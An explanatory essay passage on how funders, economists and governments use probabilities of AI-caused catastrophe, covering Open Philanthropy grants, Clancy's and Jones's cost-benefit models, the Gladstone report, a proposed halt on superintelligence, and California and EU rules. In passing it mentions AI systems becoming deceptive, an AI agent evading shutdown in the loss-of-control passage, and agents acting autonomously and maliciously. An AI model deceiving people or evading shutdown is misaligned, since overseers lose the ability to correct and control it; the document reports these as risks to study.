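Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a much larger funder. According to the technology news site TNW, it has directed about $7 billion since 2014, most of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. After the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy (2022) announced that it would hold a similar contest. Schukraft and Favaloro's *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) offered $225,000 for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 and of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. Six essays would win prizes, whether or not they moved a probability past a set threshold.

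Open Philanthropy reported that the judges' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5 to 50 percent. This was a tenfold spread within one organisation that had published a good deal of research on AI, and it evidently did not stop the organisation from making grants. But even the lowest of these estimates was well above the superforecasters' conditional median of 1 percent for extinction.

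That helps to explain why Open Philanthropy, when it announced the winners in September 2023, also announced a $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament. Each first-place essay received $50,000. Schukraft called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". In December 2022, before the results appeared, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the Institute's future research, but it had not funded the tournament.

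Several of the winning essays, chosen from 135 submissions, also argued against high estimates. One claimed that AI systems are less than 1 percent likely to become deceptive by default, and another that a common way of training AI is probably safe. Schukraft gave no new probabilities and cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument, so outsiders could not tell whether the criticism had changed Open Philanthropy's views.

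Open Philanthropy also wanted to know how new developments should change its probabilities. In a comment about the contest, Schukraft described a project to agree on cruxes with people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about AI risk. This seems to be the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which found no single crux that would close much of the gap between the two sides by 2030.

Its spending on AI has since grown rapidly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reports commitments to AI safety and related work of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Oehlsen cites no probability of catastrophe and gives two main reasons for the urgency: transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected, and a wave of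 new donations may be coming, which organisations need time to prepare for.

The organisation still uses numbers. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving announced a guide to the rough calculations it makes when it considers grants, and asked for proposals to improve forecasting with AI. But the probability of catastrophe matters less for some of its choices than for others. In the notation of the first section, a grant that costs C and removes a share r of the risk has an expected benefit per dollar of

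r × p × L / C

When a grantmaker compares two AI safety grants that address the same risk, p and L are the same for both and cancel. The better grant is the one with the higher r / C, whether the risk is 5 or 50 percent. p and L do not cancel when the grantmaker compares AI safety with malaria, because a tenfold increase in p makes every AI grant ten times as valuable but does not change the value of the malaria grant. The judges' wide range should therefore have little effect on which AI projects are funded, but it could have a large effect on the size of the AI budget.

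For now, the size of that budget also depends on staff. Oehlsen says staff time is the main limit on expansion. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post about the organisation's hiring, adds that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. If there are more good projects than people to assess them, a moderately lower probability of catastrophe might not change what the organisation funds this year.

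Oehlsen also thinks most of the funder's AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others spread their work across possible dates, which is a reasonable way to act without relying on one forecast.

A critic could cite this history in support of the permissiveness objection, since Open Philanthropy praised a challenge to its beliefs and then spent far more on the same cause. But the rapid progress that Oehlsen cites is new evidence, and the tournament's superforecasters had badly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The criticism would be easier to assess if Open Philanthropy had named, as the Future Fund did, the probability at which it would change course.

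### Clancy on whether to speed up science

Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, uses the tournament's forecasts much more directly in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). The report concerns engineered pandemics, not AI, and is not an official Open Philanthropy position. Clancy asks whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward the date when small groups can design deadly viruses. Clancy calls the period after that date the "time of perils".

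The tournament had no question about yearly risks during such a period, so Clancy inferred them. He took the median forecasts of pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100, adjusted them for the chance that AI or some other upheaval would transform the world first, and looked for a pattern of yearly risks that fitted the adjusted forecasts. Both groups' forecasts were consistent with a jump in risk around 2037 or 2038. The expert figures come from only 14 biosecurity specialists.

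| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021 percent | 0.0385 percent |
| Yearly risk of extinction from one | 0.00016 percent | 0.02286 percent |

If extinction is left aside, both groups' forecasts support faster science, even though the experts' estimate of the risk of death is 18 times the superforecasters'. In Clancy's preferred model, faster science stops being worthwhile only if the added risk of death exceeds about 0.13 percent a year, more than three times the experts' estimate.

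The extinction figures are 143-fold apart, and there the choice of group matters a great deal. Clancy treats the benefit of science as the gain from one extra year of it, and the cost as one extra year in the time of perils. If e is the yearly risk of extinction, B is the benefit, and F is the value of the long-run future, faster science is worthwhile roughly when

B > e × F

Clancy measures value in years of the whole world's present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, his preferred model implies a B of about 0.03 years, or 11 days. Dividing this by 0.0000016 gives a break-even F of about 19,000 years. The experts forecast more deaths from ordinary engineered pandemics, which reduces B to about 8 days, and with their forecasts the break-even F is 95 years. A simpler model, in which science has larger and longer-lasting effects on health, raises the two break-even values of F to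 about 91,000 and 472 years.

How much the future is worth depends partly on how long people expect civilisation to last. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects a population of around 10 billion to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view should probably worry about extinction if the experts are right, but perhaps not if the superforecasters are. But if people became ten times as rich, each year would be worth about 2.2 times as much in Clancy's model, so about 9,000 such years would be enough to reach the superforecasters' break-even point.

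Another approach is to discount future welfare by a fixed percentage each year. Under Clancy's formula, which assumes steady economic growth and a constant population, the future is worth about 130 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.1 percent, the lowest in American government guidance from 2023. At 0.2 percent, a rate from an earlier Open Philanthropy report, the future is worth about 1,750 years. In the preferred model, both rates favour slower science on the experts' forecasts and faster science on the superforecasters'. In the simpler model, the 1.1 percent rate favours faster science on either set of forecasts.

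Without discounting, F can be almost arbitrarily large. Clancy points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth more than a million years of present welfare, which would make faster science a mistake on both groups' forecasts. People can disagree about F by more orders of magnitude than the forecasters disagree about extinction, so a better forecast might not settle the argument.

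Clancy leans towards the superforecasters for three reasons. The first is that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent and the worst fifth at 7 percent. For experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. Clancy thinks this suggests that people who understood their opponents' arguments were less worried. As with the AI forecasts, though, success at predicting others' forecasts may partly reflect how well superforecasters know one another.

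He also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance that natural causes such as asteroids would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01 percent. Pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe, and superforecasters get more feedback when they are wrong. His suspicion is plausible, but the comparison is only weak evidence that experts as a group exaggerate. It divides people by their worry about AI rather than their expertise, and experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about extinction from natural causes.

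His last reason is the experts' track record, which he admits is limited. In one study, academics and superforecasters were about equally good at predicting the effects of development programmes, but superforecasters gave better ranges. In another, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, their lowest to 1.23 and their highest to 5.4, and apparently only one attack happened. But if 2.75 independent attacks were expected, there would be a 24 percent chance of seeing one or none. The result is stronger evidence against the highest estimates than against the middle ones.

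Clancy concludes that the superforecasters have about a 3 in 4 chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees an even chance that it is already too late for the pace of science to affect the danger, and an even chance that faster science would help to end the danger sooner. The chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent.

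Clancy says this 6 percent does not settle the decision, because the losses in such a world could outweigh the gains in all the others. He declines to calculate the balance because he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience, but a rough version is easy. An arithmetic mean that gives the superforecasters three quarters of the weight and the experts one quarter puts the yearly extinction risk at 0.0058 percent, 36 times the superforecasters' own figure. The experts' estimate accounts for 98 percent of that risk. The break-even F falls from 19,000 years to about 480. A geometric mean with the same weights would put it at about 5,000 years.

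The arithmetic mean is more suitable here because Clancy is asking which group is right. His other two judgements reduce the relevant risk to a quarter, if cases in which faster science would shorten the danger are counted as neutral. The break-even F is then about 1,900 years, only slightly above the 1,750 years implied by a discount rate of 0.2 percent, so someone who thinks the superforecasters are probably right can still find the decision very close.

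Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and protection against engineered pandemics as separate goals, with more weight on science. Governments often take a similar approach to climate change, promoting economic growth with one set of policies and clean energy with another. A funder can follow this advice without deciding which forecasters to trust, as long as the two goals can be separated. Clancy makes an exception for research that is unusually dangerous in itself, such as experiments that make viruses more infectious or deadly. For that research, the funder would still have to decide how large the risk is.

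## An economic estimate of how much to spend when the risk is uncertain

A national government has to choose some budget for AI safety, even if it chooses zero. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to estimate how large that budget should be. He concludes that the United States could in most cases justify spending at least 1 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP), or more than $310 billion, each year on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. He does this without settling on one probability, so his work is a good test of whether an uncertain risk can guide a budget.

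### The value of avoiding a small chance of death

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The figure is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000).

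The value is proportional to the risk.

| Risk avoided | Value per person | Share of GDP if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $100,000 | 5.9 percent a year |
| 0.38 percent | $38,000 | 2.2 percent a year |
| 0.01 percent | $1,000 | 0.06 percent a year |

Jones gives only the first case and rounds its last figure to 5 percent. The 0.38 percent is the tournament superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Even at 0.01 percent, the total for 340 million Americans is $340 billion, or $17 billion a year for 20 years.

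None of this includes benefits to future generations, so it avoids the disagreement about the value of the long-run future that dominated Clancy's calculation. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He admits there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

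The sums in the table are what people should be willing to pay to remove the risk completely. That option isn't available, so Jones needs a model of how much the risk falls as spending on safety rises.

### What the model adds

The model has five uncertain inputs. Jones gives each a baseline value and a range.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything (δ₀) | 1 percent | 0–2 percent |
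| Share of that risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50 percent | 0–100 percent |
| Effectiveness: the part of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate (ξ) | 50 percent | 0–99 percent |
| Length of the dangerous period (T) | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |

If society spends a share x of its GDP each year during the dangerous period, the remaining risk is

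δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(Tx)

The first term is the risk that spending cannot remove. The second term shrinks as spending rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. At the baseline values, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

With those values, the model's best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The best budget falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent and rises to 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent. The budget doesn't always rise when spending is more effective. It is 7.2 percent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20 percent of the removable risk and 12.5 percent if it would eliminate 80 percent. Both are below the baseline budget, because a large budget isn't worthwhile when spending achieves little and isn't necessary when spending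 is very effective.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In symbols, this is approximately when

ξ × T × (φ × δ₀ × V) < 1

V is the value of the life people would have left after the dangerous period, about 120 years of consumption at the baseline. The part in brackets is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk. The left side equals 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the left side would equal 0.3, and the best budget would be zero. Without the approximation, the model gives a break-even risk of about 0.24 percent.

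The simple calculation gives a reason to doubt these budgets, although Jones doesn't compare the two. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If so, T should drop out of the condition for zero spending. The left side would then be 0.3 at the baseline values, and the break-even risk would be about 2.4 percent, which is above Jones's whole range.

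### The simulation

Because Jones is uncertain about the inputs, he uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws each input at random from its range, with every value equally likely, and finds the best budget for that combination. It repeats this process 10 million times.

| | Main version | Risk drawn from 0–10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Average best budget | 8.1 percent of GDP | 20.7 percent of GDP |
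| Runs in which the best budget is zero | 33.1 percent | 12.8 percent |
| Runs in which it is at least 1 percent of GDP | 65.1 percent | 86.5 percent |

Jones presented the same results in slides from August 2025. In a third version, people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, and the average budget is 18.4 percent of GDP.

In the main version of the simulation, the optimal budget is above zero but below 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of runs. It is almost always either zero or very large, so the model offers little support for a cautious compromise. Like the baseline case, however, the simulation does not count every year's cost. Doing so would lower the optimal budget to zero in most runs.

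The 8.1 percent figure is the average of the best budgets across runs, each for a government that knows all the inputs. It is not a recommended budget, because a real government has to choose one without knowing which run resembles the world. The expected benefit in the model is proportional to the risk, so if the other inputs are fixed, a real government should choose the budget that is best for its average probability of extinction.

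### Changing how the risk is drawn

A risk drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 percent averages 1 percent. It is as likely to be above 1 percent as below it, and only one draw in 200 falls below 0.01 percent. Many forecasters give numbers that low, at least for the near future. The tournament's median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2050 were 0.03 percent among superforecasters and 1.1 percent among AI experts.

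Someone who is unsure of the order of magnitude could instead spread the draws evenly over factors of ten, so that a risk between 0.001 and 0.01 percent is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1 percent. Jones did not try this, but the average is easy to calculate. For a draw of this kind between a and b, it is (b − a) / ln(b/a). From 0.0001 to 2 percent, this gives

(2 − 0.0001) / ln(20,000) ≈ 0.2 percent

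The average risk is a fifth of Jones's, although the highest possible risk is the same. Half of the draws are now below 0.014 percent. The most that each person should pay to remove the risk completely falls from $100,000 to $20,000, which is still 1.2 percent of GDP a year for 20 years. Spending a great deal is therefore still justified if it can remove the risk completely.

It may not hold if spending is only as effective as Jones assumes. The next table gives the best single budget for each way of drawing the risk. These budgets were again calculated separately from Jones's simulation, but they use his treatment of costs and his baseline values for everything else.

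| How the risk is drawn | Average risk | Best single budget |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 2 percent | 1 percent | 15.8 percent of GDP |
| Evenly over factors of ten, 0.0001 to 2 percent | 0.2 percent | Zero |
| Evenly over factors of ten, 0.0001 to 20 percent | 1.6 percent | About 21 percent of GDP |

The budget in the second row is zero because an average risk of 0.2 percent is just below the model's break-even risk of 0.24 percent. If spending a year's GDP eliminated 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best budget at the same average risk would be nearly 4 percent of GDP.

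Raising the top of the range to 20 percent, as in the third row, matters more because it increases the average eightfold. The highest tenfold band, from 2 to 20 percent, contains fewer than a fifth of the draws but contributes 90 percent of the average. A few high numbers dominate the arithmetic mean, as they do when funders' estimates are pooled. The case for a large budget therefore depends mainly on the top of the range, and lowering the bottom further does little to justify a small one.

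Jones's own distribution stops at 2 percent, which excludes the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although the survey's general question had no time limit. But its even spread gives very little weight to the possibility that the risk is tiny. No evidence clearly favours one distribution, and the choice can change the recommended spending from nothing to a fifth of the economy. This makes the permissiveness objection stronger than it appears from Jones's fairly reassuring percentages, though a critic of his budget can at least see which assumption to dispute.

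### What the money would buy

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The average budget of 8.1 percent of GDP would be about $2.5 trillion a year. Even 1 percent of GDP is about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, and a shortage of staff already limits that funder.

Nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes. Jones's range for the effectiveness of spending runs from 0 to 99 percent, which excludes almost nothing. In his August 2025 slides, Jones leaves open which strategies would be effective, but suggests slowing AI down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine.

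Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that it was fairly clear what countries were paying for during Covid-19, but less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how quickly companies develop AI. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, saying that sharply slowing AI's improvement is the only known method of dealing with the risk from superintelligent AI. This seems too strong, because developers also test, monitor and contain their systems, which may help. But it is hard to see how trillions of dollars a year could be usefully spent on research and testing alone. A slowdown could easily cost that much, mostly in lost growth rather than government spending.

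Smaller sums are easier to assess. In a talk called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones said it was easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Over ten years this would cost each American about $2,900. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. It would have to remove 3 percent of a 1 percent risk, or 15 percent of a 0.2 percent risk. It could not break even on a 0.01 percent risk, because the required reduction is three times the risk itself.

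At Jones's baseline effectiveness, the same money would lower a 1 percent risk by only about 0.01 points. A government would have to find projects nearly three times as effective, which is quite possible if it funds the best ones first. An extra $1 billion is much easier to justify, because even if the risk is only 0.01 percent, the money needs to remove just 0.3 percent of that risk. The minister can be far more confident about expanding today's small programmes than about spending 1 percent of GDP.

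Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly but doubts that governments will spend on Jones's scale. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone but have a much better-defined engineering remedy. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the risk of an asteroid killing the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values the years a person would have left after a decade.

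The low figure describes what governments have done, which may not be what they should do. Chevalier suggests that voters may find such small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may rely on others to pay. The second problem could be worse for AI. One country's safety research would help everyone, but if a country slowed its own AI industry, others might develop AI faster to gain an advantage. Slowing the industry could then cost a great deal and remove little risk, however high the initial probability was.

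### How much risk is worth taking for faster growth

If safety mainly requires slower AI, people must give up economic growth to get it. Jones had already asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for that growth. That question differs from how much to spend once somebody is certain to build the technology, so a person can consistently accept a 4 percent risk and also spend heavily to reduce it.

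The answer depends on risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones represents it with a coefficient. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. At 2, well-being has a ceiling. Jones sets the value of a year of life today at six times a year's consumption, so with a coefficient of 2

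well-being = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption relative to today's. Well-being is 6 now and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. An instant jump to infinite wealth would therefore be worth at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, or 14 percent. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually provide much of the same gain, and allowing for this lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

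Jones calculates the highest acceptable one-time risk for several outcomes.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10 percent a year | AI also halves death rates | Instant infinite wealth, same death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent |

His slides summarise the results for faster growth alone as a fall from 33 percent to "2 percent or less". The 33 percent comes from a simpler model in which AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. With a coefficient of 1, people in that model would use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich if they survived. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, they would not use AI at all, so a twofold disagreement about the risk is enough to change the decision.

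Halving death rates makes so much difference because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones's model counts only a person's total chance of dying, so it treats deaths from cancer and AI alike. Under the model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than that, and treating it as worse would lower the acceptable risks.

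Evidence about risk aversion is inconclusive. Jones prefers coefficients above 1, which economists often use, but Lashkari infers a coefficient of only 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the value of a life rises with income. In Jones's model, values that low would make any risk short of certain extinction acceptable in exchange for permanent growth of 10 percent a year, because the future would be infinitely valuable. Few people would accept that conclusion, so the model is probably unsuitable for such extreme cases, or the studies don't apply to them.

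The break-even point is therefore uncertain too. For faster growth alone, it varies about 18-fold across the coefficients in the table. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is below all the break-even points, and Yudkowsky's of over 95 percent is above them. The 3 percent estimate from the tournament's AI experts falls between the break-even points for coefficients of 2 and 3. Two ministers who trusted those experts could still disagree about whether to allow the technology because they valued extra wealth differently, and a more precise forecast close to 3 percent would not resolve their disagreement.

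These comparisons assume that society must use AI now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. An extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, allows for a pause to work on safety and for growth that doesn't depend on AI. It finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones also notes that the entrepreneurs designing AI may be more willing to gamble than most of the people who would share the consequences.

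## How governments and their advisers have used the numbers

No government appears to have used a probability of extinction to set a budget, though Jones's model would let a finance ministry do so. Officials have mentioned such probabilities to show that informed people are worried, and advocates have quoted them to support proposals. The rules governments have written mostly depend on other things.

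### Numbers as a sign of concern

Lina Khan's 15 percent is probably the best-known figure from a serving American official, and she presented it as an optimist's estimate. At 15 percent, the policy in the first section would return 30 times its cost, so the figure is hardly reassuring if taken literally. No public document connects it to anything the Federal Trade Commission did under her leadership.

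Khan's answer may even have been taken to mean the opposite. An advisory document written for the State Department lists her beside Elon Musk among prominent people who have warned of existential risk from AI, according to KRDO, an American broadcaster that carried CNN's story.

People who give percentages elsewhere can also leave them out in more formal settings. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Dario Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" that within two or three years AI would enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. In other settings he has put the chance of a different event, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, at 10 to 25 percent. A senator could read "substantial" as 5 percent or as 60, much as Kennedy misread "a fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs.

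### The State Department's advisers and their 4 to 20 percent

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the document that lists Khan, is the clearest case of a government paying for advice that included a range. According to TIME, the State Department commissioned it in November 2022 for $250,000 from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs American officials. It draws on conversations with more than 200 people in government, industry and research. Harris, Harris and Beall state on the title page that the views are their own and not those of the State Department, so the document's numbers are not government estimates.

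Gladstone asked staff at leading AI companies to privately share their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Gladstone described these estimates as informal and probably biased, according to the Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*.

The sample was also tiny. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, quotes a later post in which Harris said the team had asked "5-10" people and that the 20 percent was "slightly more anomalous" than the rest. Harris added that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case. They may have known something others didn't, but with so few respondents the pattern could easily be chance.

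It is also unclear what they were forecasting. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, thought 4 to 20 percent would make no sense as the chance of an existential catastrophe in a single year. A 20 percent yearly risk would imply an 89 percent chance within ten years. But if the event could be as small as 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, Mowshowitz put the risk near the low end of the range and would not have bet against it at 26 to 1, which are fair odds for a probability of 3.7 percent.

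Unlike most estimates in this debate, these had a deadline that has passed. The year 2024 ended without an incident of this kind. That outcome had a 96 percent chance under the lowest estimate and an 80 percent chance under the highest. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds in favour of the lowest estimate by only 1.2. A reader who had considered the two equally likely should now give the lowest a probability of about 55 percent.

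The argument for Gladstone's proposals depends little on the range. In its executive summary, *Defense in Depth* gives no probability and calls the timescale and degree of risk "highly uncertain". It argues instead that the worst outcomes would be extreme and irreversible, that competition pushes companies to neglect safety, and that a plan therefore needs a wide margin of safety. Harris and colleagues recommend interim safeguards, then an agency that can license AI development, legal liability for developers and, eventually, an international body to check that countries comply.

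Their example of a numerical rule uses a breakout timeline, which is the time someone would need to train from scratch a system as good as the current best. They illustrate a licensing regime that keeps this at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4. In a reply to Mowshowitz, a member of the Gladstone team said that even the document's thresholds for computing power were only illustrations. A regulator could follow the whole method without deciding whether the risk was 4 percent or 20 percent.

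The lack of direct evidence gave critics a stronger objection than the width of the range did. Krietzberg reports that the full document concedes there is no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, or that it would behave safely. The case for licensing rests on theoretical arguments and on experiments with weaker systems, and adding ten people's guesses doesn't make those arguments much stronger.

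When journalists asked the White House about the document, a spokesperson pointed to President Biden's existing executive order on AI and his wish for bipartisan legislation. In the reply that The Business Standard quotes, the spokesperson didn't mention the probabilities. No public document shows that the 4 to 20 percent range changed a decision at the State Department or the White House.

### Quoting the estimates that suit a proposal

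Advocates have given the numbers more weight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

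To show that the danger is widely recognised, they cite Bengio's 20 percent, Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, and the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In that survey, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The other 62 percent put the chance below 10 percent, and the survey's median for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. The passage acknowledges no low estimates, such as the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which would have made the danger look less widely recognised.

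The selection matters less to their conclusion than one might expect. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because societies already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, such as nuclear accidents. A danger 300 times less likely would have a probability of about 0.03 percent. The superforecasters' estimate is more than ten times higher than that, so it would also be unacceptable by this standard.

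But the comparison leaves out cost. Nuclear safety rules still let people have nuclear power, whereas the proposed agreement would withhold the most advanced AI. Using Jones's value of a life, removing a 0.38 percent risk of extinction is worth about 2.2 percent of GDP a year for 20 years. Removing a 10 percent risk is worth about 26 times as much, if the value stays proportional to the risk. A halt that cost 10 percent of GDP a year would easily be worth it if the risk were 10 percent, but not if it were 0.38 percent, unless it brought other large benefits. Scher and colleagues do expect some, including less misuse of AI and less mass unemployment. Even so, readers who see only the high estimates will miss how much the case for a halt that expensive depends on them.

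Equally clear cases of opponents of regulation quoting the low estimates are hard to find. Sceptics seem to prefer to reject the practice of making estimates. LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess, and Krietzberg quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, as saying "There's no science in X risk". He isn't opposed to regulation, but wants governments to deal with the harm that AI already does.

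Opponents of a bill may also do better to reject the numbers than to quote a low estimate. A lobbyist who quoted the superforecasters' median would tell legislators that the chance of human extinction from AI is about 1 in 260, and few legislators would consider that low enough to justify doing nothing.

### What the rules depend on

Some safety rules do use a probability. American nuclear regulators aim for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will suffer serious damage. Aircraft designers must show that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support these figures with records of how often pumps, valves and engines fail. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, so lawmakers have mostly relied on things officials can observe.

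California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material. The law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and their duties are the same whether their chief executives put the chance of extinction at 0.01 percent or 25 percent. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The strictest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and following it, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

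The law's definition also concerns disasters much smaller than extinction, about which forecasters disagree much less. In the 2026 panel, experts' and superforecasters' median probabilities for an AI disaster of roughly this size were only eight percentage points apart. California passed its law before those forecasts existed, so they cannot have influenced it, but they suggest that legislators can write useful rules about harms whose likelihood informed people largely agree on.

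The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by calling for companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of several systemic risks, including loss of control. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company can give its estimate as a percentage range or in words such as "moderate". It then decides whether the risk is acceptable using tiers that it defines mainly by what its model can do. The code sets no probability of catastrophe above which a company must stop.

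Even if it did, companies might not be measuring the same thing. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that "loss of control" appears in California's law, the EU code and a Senate bill, but that policymakers lack a shared, usable definition. The *Playbook* proposes grading such events by severity (how many people they harm and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Without such distinctions, one company could count an AI agent that evades shutdown for an hour while another counts only a permanent takeover, and their estimates could differ by orders of magnitude even if they agreed about the risks.

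The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a federal programme to test advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Officials would try to produce better probabilities, but developers would have to submit to testing whatever those probabilities were.

A licensing agency like the one Harris and colleagues recommend would go further, because it could refuse to let a company develop or release a system. Someone would still have to judge the probability of catastrophe and decide how much danger is too much, but that would become the regulator's job.

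Scientific advice to governments also tends to describe capabilities. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, found that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Later systems might be able to, and Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Testers can check a finding about current systems, and people could accept it whether they put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 percent or 50 percent. Such a finding is therefore easier to agree on than a probability of catastrophe, but it is less informative about whether to prepare for one.

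A rule based on capabilities or computing power still relies on an implicit judgement about risk, because somebody has to choose the threshold. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². They admit that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous abilities, and they choose low limits because they think setting them too high would do far more harm than setting them too low.

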